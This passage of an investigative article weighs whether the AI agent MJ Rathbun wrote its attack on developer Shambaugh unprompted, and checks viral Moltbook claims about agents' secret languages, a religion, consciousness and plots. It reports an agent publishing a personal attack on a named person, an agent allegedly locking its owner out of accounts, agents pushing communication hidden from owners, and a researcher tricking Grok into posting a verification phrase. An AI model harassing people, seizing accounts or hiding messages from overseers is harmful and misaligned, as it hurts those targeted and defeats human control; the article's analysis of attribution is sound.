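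The owner also doesn't say in the statement whether the agent reported Shambaugh's rejection before it wrote the article. If it did, and the owner answered "respond how you want", then the owner nudged the agent to respond, though not to attack. All the owner's denials could still be true in that case.

### The personality file

The file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, to "call things out", to champion free speech, and not to let people or other AIs "bully or intimidate" it. A model with these instructions might plausibly respond badly to having its code rejected because it is an AI.

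But the file also contains "Don't be an asshole", "Charm over cruelty" and "Brevity is mandatory", none of which fits a 1,100-word personal attack. If the agent had replied with one good-humored sentence, people could have attributed that to the file too.

The owner could not say when two of the file's most combative passages, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. The file invites the agent to revise it, and the agent could have picked up ideas from the time it spent on Moltbook early on. But the file also instructs the agent to tell the user about any change, and the free-speech passage misspells "amendment", which The Shamblog takes as a sign of a human author.

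Shambaugh noticed that the owner's statement had curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight ones, and concluded that the owner had written the statement in a word processor. In the file as he reproduces it, the "Don't stand down" passage also has curly apostrophes, while the rest has straight ones. He doesn't mention this, but by the same reasoning a person may well have pasted that passage in. Alternatively, the agent could have copied it from a web page, or one of the owner's other models could have written it.

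### Shambaugh's probabilities

After reading the statement, Shambaugh gave his odds on three explanations.

| Explanation | Probability | Some of the evidence he lists for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without the owner instructing, reviewing or approving the article | 75% | Continuous activity; articles written too fast for a person; the owner's denial; a personality file that fits; an apology and no further attacks |
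| The owner ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous owner; no private logs; a six-day wait; the ability to message the agent throughout; possible motives such as attention |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand, and there was no agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; reports of people posing as agents on Moltbook |

He splits the first explanation into two versions, one where the owner wrote a combative file and one where the agent gradually made it combative. He doesn't give separate odds for the two versions, and thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between.

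Much of the evidence for the first explanation counts only against the third. An agent that the owner had told to hit back would also have worked through the night, written quickly and made things up. If the third explanation is excluded, the odds are 75 to 20 that the owner neither ordered nor approved the article, a probability of about 79%. Only the remaining, weaker evidence can support that figure.

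The owner's denial is weak evidence, since an owner who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. Shambaugh notes that the agent also posted its personality file, which matches the owner's copy except for several missing lines at the end. But the owner could publish on the agent's blog, so the two copies aren't independent.

The agent's apology seems odd for someone who wanted to cause trouble, but the owner's message about acting more professionally may have prompted it. Shambaugh also reasons that an owner who was present would have taken the article down after the apology. However, the owner says the agent had reported the criticism and received a reply. The article would also have stayed up if the owner knew about the row and did nothing.

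The owner's decision to come forward is perhaps the best evidence for the first explanation. Nobody had publicly traced the agent to a person, so an owner who had ordered the attack could have stayed silent. Even so, 20% seems a little low for the second explanation. Shambaugh's categories also have no clear place for an owner who wrote "respond how you want" and thought no more about it.

The evidence for the third explanation is weaker than it looks. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook activity. This is evidently Li's 54.8%, but that figure measures irregular posting times.

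### The four questions applied

| Question | Most likely answer | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| What woke the agent? | A scheduled job that checked GitHub for mentions | Mainly the owner's word |
| What led it to publish? | Standing instructions to respond on GitHub and to blog about its dealings there | The owner's word and the agent's earlier blog posts |
| What set the target? | The model, after Shambaugh rejected its code | The public record of the rejection; only the owner's word that nobody suggested him |
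| Who chose the words? | The model | Speed, style and factual errors |

If these answers are right, the agent wrote the article only partly on its own initiative. The owner had asked for regular posts about what happened on GitHub, which included the rejection, but nobody had asked the agent to attack the person responsible for it.

The agent may have answered in a blog post on its website because the rejection had cited that site as evidence that it was an AI, as one of Shambaugh's readers pointed out.

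### Unrequested is not the same as unencouraged

The owner's denial concerns whether anybody requested the article, either in a message or in a standing instruction. A complete set of messages and files could settle that. Even if none of them asked for the article, they could have encouraged it by making it noticeably more likely. Encouragement is a matter of degree, and testing for it requires a controlled replay with the suspect lines removed.

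Suppose that in a hypothetical test, the agent published an attack in 20 of 100 replays with its actual personality file and in 1 of 100 with OpenClaw's default file. The changes to the file would then account for 19 of the 20 attacks, although no line in it asked for one. But the agent would not have published an attack in the other 80 replays with the actual file, so the owner could still be honestly surprised by one.

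Nobody appears to have run this test, and people disagree about how provocative the file is. The Shamblog quotes the blogger Theahura, who considers it "a very tame configuration" but is suspicious of the lines about being a god and championing free speech. Shambaugh finds it unremarkable compared with the elaborate prompts people use to get around models' safety training, but also "primed for drama". In the interview with Weiss, he said the agent's behavior was not far outside the role the file gave it. A model plays the character it is given, and the internet is full of opinionated people who lash out.

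The owner's short replies may have mattered as much as the file. An agent often told "you respond, dont ask me" has good reason to post without asking, even if its files include OpenClaw's default rule to ask first. By replying this way, the owner gave up the best chance to stop the article, probably without seeing the replies as encouragement.

If the agent wrote the combative lines itself, the owner's part was to leave it running with a file it could change. In that case, I don't think it's clear whether the owner encouraged the attack.

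### What would settle the matter

The owner is the only source for the claims that no message requested the attack, that the owner didn't read the article before it was posted, and that the published file is the one the agent had that night. If people believed all three, the owner would avoid some of the blame and perhaps a lawsuit, and would have a much more interesting experiment to report.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the owner never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the article. The apology was conditional, beginning "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Money may have been involved, since somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading online, but Shambaugh thinks unrelated opportunists were more likely responsible.

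The session log for that Tuesday night and Wednesday morning could settle most of this. If a scheduled check had started the run and the owner had sent nothing since the rejection, the second explanation would be very unlikely, unless the owner had given the order in advance. If the owner had sent a message, its wording would show whether it asked for an attack, a response or something else. Comparing the log with the chat history could help show whether the owner had removed anything.

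An investigator would also need the scheduled jobs and the earlier versions of the personality file. Shambaugh publicly asked for the file's history before the owner came forward. The model companies' records would be less helpful than usual because the owner had split the work among the companies.

The owner published none of these logs, but could have published a few redacted lines without revealing their identity. According to a farewell note in the owner's name, the virtual machine would be permanently deleted, so the logs may no longer exist.

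### Objections and later developments

Many people doubted that the agent had acted alone. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) wrote, correctly, that nobody could know whether it had without seeing the prompt. The commenter added that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. That point doesn't depend on whether the agent acted alone, because an owner can be responsible for an unattended agent even without having requested what it did.

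404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and compares the case to Moltbook, where people had passed off their own activity as impressive AI behavior. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) also uses the word "Allegedly". Given the 59 hours of activity, it is probably too cautious to question whether an agent existed, but reasonable to question whether it acted on its own.

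Évelyne, a reader of The Shamblog, raised a more specific objection. She found the article too different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that the owner had been role-playing through the agent, took the rejection personally and prompted a reply. That is possible, and the owner's earlier chats would show whether they role-played this way. But most of the blog was about code, and a model would probably change its tone when writing about discrimination.

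Shambaugh thinks it matters little who prompted the article, because targeted harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. A reader called "ag" disagreed, arguing that people can pass off deliberate cruelty as a malfunction if nobody asks who was behind it. The difference may be small for the person attacked. But if the owner ordered the article, the remedy is to find and punish such owners, whereas if nobody requested it, that is a reason to require approval before agents publish anything about a named person.

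The owner shut the agent down after Shambaugh asked. In the interview on March 9, Shambaugh told Weiss he found the owner's hands-off account "more probable than not". He also said he didn't consider the article libelous, although he had called it defamatory in February. He had found a few clues to the owner's location but chose not to publish them. To identify the owner for certain, he said, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena Google, and perhaps keep tracing from there.

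## How the headline claims about Moltbook were checked

Shambaugh had days of GitHub records, the agent's personality file and eventually a statement from its owner. People who checked Moltbook's famous posts in early February usually had only a screenshot, an account name and a link to the owner's X account. The four stories that drew most of the attention were that agents were inventing secret languages, had founded a religion, had become conscious, and were plotting against people.

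### The secret-language screenshots

Over the weekend of January 31, people on X shared screenshots of agents discussing how to keep their owners from reading their conversations. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked into three of the most popular screenshots. Two showed posts by agents whose owners were marketing AI messaging apps. One of these posts proposed that agents create their own language, and Stewart described the bot's owner as "a guy who is marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app" (Reason, 2026). Stewart thought the post in the third screenshot might never have existed.

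The most useful check that week used only the public link between an agent and its owner. It showed that two owners had a commercial reason to want such posts, but not that they asked for them. An agent that has spent days helping to build a messaging app has the app in its memory and may recommend it unasked.

An agent called eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander reports that the agent's owner had created the app it preferred. He calls this a story about "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human puppeteering. In either case, the agent was promoting its owner's product, so the alarming reading that it was conspiring against its owner fails.

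News reports stated the finding about the third screenshot with increasing certainty. Reason reported on February 2 that the post "may have never existed". A day later, Fortune reported that it "didn't actually exist". Li then described Stewart's work as covering several of the screenshots behind headlines about AI consciousness, although the three described in the news reports were about private communication. If a search doesn't find a post, somebody may have faked the screenshot, or somebody may have deleted the post or changed its text while the database was open. Only a copy saved at the time could show which happened.

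### The lobster religion

RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026), an excerpt from a Forbes report, makes the claim in its title and adds that the agents were talking "with little human oversight". The religion has five tenets, including "memory is sacred" and "the shell is mutable", and treats a lobster's molting as a model for discarding old information while keeping what matters. Hyde's *Prophet bots* (2026) reports that by June it had 32 verses, three rituals and a website claiming 1,061 adherents.

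Accounts differ on which agent founded the religion. Hyde credits RenBot, which called itself the Shellbreaker. Alexander names Memeothy, the First Prophet, and says the first 64 agents to join became the prophets. The earliest post Li found, from 20:40 UTC on January 29, includes the words "63 Prophet seats remain". That fits Alexander's version better, since a founder would already have taken one of the 64 seats. RenBot may have written much of the scripture.

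An owner known as rk said that their agent had started the submolt for Crustafarianism, a religion, "while I slept". Alexander added this claim to his first Astral Codex Ten article, commenting that if it was true, the religion must be the work of real AIs. He was less sure in his second article. He thought most of the forum's new faiths were about as advanced as a religion a person could found in four hours, but Crustafarianism had somehow got beyond that, and he suspected intervention, "maybe divine, more likely human".

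The owner's claim to have been asleep can be partly checked against the time of Li's earliest post, 20:40 UTC. That was 12:40 p.m. in California, 3:40 p.m. in New York and 4:40 a.m. the next day in Singapore. An owner in the Americas would therefore probably have been awake, although rk may have meant the hours that followed. Being asleep also rules out only a message sent at that time. An owner can suggest a religion before going to bed, or write a personality file that makes one likely, and still be surprised by the result on waking.

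Li reached the opposite conclusion from evidence that is no better. The account behind the earliest post had very irregular posting times, and Li thinks the post's absurd humor and exact numbers bear "the hallmarks of human creative composition". But a model can easily write mock scripture with exact numbers, and the agent's software has a lobster as its mascot, so the agent could have chosen the animal without a person suggesting it.

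*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of the forum's first nine days, reports that agents "spontaneously" developed organized religion within three to five days. Public posts can show that a religion appeared and how quickly it spread, but not whether it was spontaneous. Checking that would require rk's session log and personality file, which nobody appears to have published.

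### Posts about consciousness

Elon Musk said that Moltbook marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Agents were writing lines such as "I can't tell if I'm experiencing or simulating experiencing", which Hyde quotes from Dominus. Readers could take such posts as evidence that the agents were conscious, or only that they had raised the subject by themselves. Tracing who prompted a post could not test whether the agents were conscious. Tech Brew (2026) points out that a model predicting what a forum full of bots would sound like might write the same things without being sentient.

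Li's tracing is relevant to the second idea. The first match in Li's data is the launch-day post about error correction described earlier, from an account with irregular posting times. Li writes that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness", but bases this only on a statistic about when the account posted and has no message from any human to that agent.

There is also good evidence that models take up this subject without being asked. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic had reported that two copies of Claude drifted into talk of cosmic bliss when told to discuss whatever they wanted. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent running a vending machine and the agent supervising it spent nights chatting about "eternal transcendence". Szeider's agents philosophized about their own nature with no forum to imitate.

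A forum adds to this tendency. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Simon Willison recounts telling The New York Times that the bots had coaxed one another into talking like the machines in classic science fiction. None of this shows that a particular famous post was unprompted, but of the four stories, this one is the easiest to explain without an owner's request.

### Manifestos against humanity

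A New York Post headline quoted by Reason read "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall." On Sunday, February 1, the X user @KookCapitalLLC posted screenshots showing how they had directed their own bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity", according to The Daily Dot. If the screenshots are genuine, the plan was posted at the owner's request, and it is one of the few notorious posts whose origin is known.

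The screenshots don't support the same user's conclusions that everything on Moltbook was fake and that humans were posting "through the backend". They concern one post, and they show an owner instructing an agent, not posting in its place. Tech Brew expected any version of Moltbook to produce a manifesto about destroying humanity, because people have written so many stories about robots taking over. An agent could have learned the genre from those stories and written a manifesto with no instruction beyond an invitation to post.

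The headline also overstated how common such posts were. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 21 pro-human expressions for every anti-human one, so less than 5% of the content that took a side was hostile. Even Li's loose keyword search matched only 0.43% of posts before the shutdown.

Some stories concerned what agents did away from the forum. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* recounts that an agent with the goal "save the environment" spammed other agents with advice, then allegedly locked its owner out of every account until someone physically unplugged it. The lockout would be much easier to check than a manifesto, because the companies running those accounts would have records of the password changes. If it happened, the owner had set the goal but presumably hadn't asked for the lockout. The newsletter includes the word "allegedly" and a warning about attribution, but readers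 can easily drop both when they repeat the story.

### Asking the owner

A few people asked owners directly. Someone asked one owner whether an embarrassing story his agent had posted was true. According to Astral Codex Ten, his whole answer was "We don't talk about it", with two laughing emoji. The reply doesn't confirm the story, though it suggests he was enjoying the attention.

Alexander had more success with an agent called Emma, which told a story about something that had happened to its owner the previous year. Other agents doubted it, since OpenClaw had existed for only a couple of months. Emma replied that its owner had described the same events on Reddit. Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old and gave the assistant's name as Emma. The story was therefore probably true, or at least older than Moltbook. But Alexander couldn't tell how the agent "remembered" it, and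 wondered whether the owner had suggested the post.

Finding that a post's story is false doesn't settle who prompted it either, because an agent can invent a story without its owner's help, and owners can also request true ones. Another agent thanked a fellow poster for a new way of working and said that it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs. Astral Codex Ten dismisses this as made up, because no current agent could spend weeks on such a debate.

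### Li's search for the first posters

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how ideas and manipulation spread online, examined about 47,000 posts from the forum's first three days. It concluded that attribution between people and AI was "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence posts through several channels that Moltbook's design couldn't block. This is a sound conclusion about what public posts can prove, but it is too sweeping when applied to every post, since an owner's product or a published screenshot can make one explanation much more likely.

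Li objected that the institute had treated the difficulty as a conclusion instead of a problem to solve, and tried to solve it by finding where each theme began. For six themes, Li searched posts and comments for keywords, took the earliest match, and checked how regularly the account behind it posted.

| Theme | Earliest match (UTC) | Posting times of that account | Verdict under Li's revised rules |
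|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | January 28, 19:25 | Irregular | Likely human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | January 29, 00:42 | Very irregular | Likely human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | January 29, 20:40 | Very irregular | Likely human-seeded |
| Anti-human posts | January 30, 01:01 | In between (CoV 0.88) | Likely human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not stated | Too few posts to tell | Suggested by the platform |
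| Secret languages | Not stated | Too few posts to tell | Mixed |

Li's first version reports that three of the six themes began with irregular accounts. The revision reports that four of the six show "strong markers of human involvement". The fourth is the anti-human theme, which Li reclassified because it declined after the shutdown, not because of new evidence about who started it. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the rise from three to four isn't a sign that the tracing improved.

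The first version's abstract also contains the sentence that news outlets repeated most readily: "No viral phenomenon originated from a clearly autonomous agent". Li could classify only four of the six first posters, so this means that none of those four posted regularly. In the first version, 26.5% of all classified accounts were regular, so four accounts picked at random would include no regular ones 29% of the time (0.735⁴). With the revision's figure of 15.3%, the chance is 51%. Li would therefore have had a good chance of writing the same sentence even if posting times had nothing to do with who started a theme.

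All four accounts were also active before the shutdown, so the outage gap alone could have made any that returned look irregular. The "human-influenced" label applies to whole accounts rather than individual posts. An agent's unprompted post from Thursday could therefore be counted as coming from a "human-influenced" account because its owner repeatedly asked for cryptocurrency posts on Saturday.

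The earliest keyword match may not be the source of the theme either. Li's search terms for consciousness include "existence" and "awareness", and those for secret languages include "communicate in", which would match an agent offering to communicate in Indonesian. Even a first match that is on topic may not have influenced later posts. Many agents run on the same few models and could arrive at the same idea separately, so the agent behind the post that made the headlines may never have seen the first one. The idea may also have come from an owner's chat, a private message or a post missing from Li's collection.

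Li's procedure also had no verdict for a theme that an agent started. It could only classify a theme as likely human-seeded, suggested by the platform, or mixed, whatever the data looked like.

Li also notes that, on average, 91% of the matches for these themes were top-level posts, not replies, and concludes that people were injecting the themes from outside. But Moltbook's own checklist had a step for writing new posts, so an agent that read a manifesto and then wrote its own would add to that 91% without any person being involved.

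The result on popularity reversed between the versions. In the earlier version, discussions started by regular accounts drew more comments, 24.8 on average against 21.8, and Li suggested that agents preferred posts by other autonomous agents. In the revision, discussions started by irregular accounts drew more, 24.3 against 14.7, and Li suggested that people had written those posts to attract replies. Neither explanation has any support beyond the result it was meant to explain.

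### People who posed as agents

Others tested whether a person could get onto the forum. A Wired reporter got on fairly easily with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*. 404 Media reported that the exposed database let people post as any agent.

*Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly gained a verified Moltbook account in the name of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Moltbook verifies an agent when its owner's X account posts a code phrase, and O'Reilly tricked Grok into posting the phrase from the X account it uses to reply to the public. An account called Grok, apparently the same one, published what Alexander calls a "surprisingly deep and tender post" about its love for Musk. Alexander had already suspected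 a fake, because Grok lacked the software an agent needs to post on Moltbook, but the verification had puzzled him.

These tests show that a verified account could belong to somebody other than its apparent owner, and that a reporter could post in an agent's voice. They don't show how many people did these things. O'Reilly told Field that he suspected people of scripting some of the most viral posts but hadn't investigated. He thought the true share was "close to impossible to measure", because posts arrive through a programming interface and nobody can see what produced them.

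### From "agents did it" to "people did it"

By the first week of February, many commentators had gone from one unsupported conclusion to another. Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agent systems, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". People do install the software, create the accounts and write or accept the instructions. But an agent that wakes on a timer, finds a subject in its log and posts about it has not been explicitly told to write that post. Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents later posted for a week under standing instructions, and no one asked them for a particular post.

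Press reports of Li's paper similarly claimed more than it showed. Complex said Li had found that many humans were writing in the character of their agents. The paper actually found that many accounts posted at irregular times, which Li interpreted as a sign that owners were prompting them. Neither the finding nor the interpretation is about people writing the posts themselves.

The mistake in these cases is to treat proof that a person could have written a post as proof that a person did. Evidence that a person did would be a request in a chat history, a key in use from an unfamiliar address, or an owner's admission. Checkers had something of this kind for the Grok account and the "overthrow humanity" post, and commercial motives for two of the secret-language posts. For most of the rest, they had evidence only that a person could have written them.

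Alexander's agent wrote comments much like those on the forum, which shows that a model could have written them. Some enthusiasts made the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction by assuming that models had written them unasked.

Stewart was more careful than many of the people who cited him. He told Fortune that the content was probably a mix of text by people, text by AI, and AI text that people had steered. He told Field that Moltbook was "not a very clean experiment" for observing how AI behaves, but insisted that scheming by AI systems was a real concern.

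Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, did much to spread the story when he called the agents' behavior "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. After people accused him of exaggerating, he wrote that much of the activity was spam and scams, and that "a lot of it is explicitly prompted and fake". He gave no figure for "a lot", and nobody else had a reliable one. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* reports that he also called the site "a dumpster fire", mainly for its security. He withdrew most or all of his suggestion that the agents were organizing themselves, but he still thought that a network of so many capable agents, each with its own data and tools, was unprecedented.

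### Why checking was so hard

Checkers often worked from screenshots while the site was slow, offline or changing. Alexander stopped his first investigation because Moltbook had become too slow to use. The shutdown began the next day, at the height of the publicity, so anyone who looked up a viral post that weekend might have found nothing because the site was down. Those who did find the post still couldn't see the owner's messages or the personality file, and for January posts they couldn't be sure the right agent had used the key.

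People also had financial reasons to mislead. A post in which an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king received 316,416 upvotes, far more than any other post in the site's history and more than Alexander thought its members could have cast. A cryptocurrency token in the agent's name soon had a listed value of $4.35 million, and anyone holding such a token gains if buyers believe that the agent acts alone. Astral Codex Ten treats the whole campaign as a person's work, which seems right, although the upvotes are evidence of manipulated voting and don't show who wrote the post. Karpathy suspected another financial motive, the share of advertising revenue that people can earn from attention on social media.

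News coverage also came much faster than evidence. Moltbook opened on a Wednesday, and by the following Monday the religion and the supposed plot were in the news. Stewart's findings appeared in the press that same Monday, but they covered only three screenshots. The first version of Li's paper appeared on Saturday, February 7. When Hyde returned to Crustafarianism in June, it was still unclear how far a person had directed the religion.
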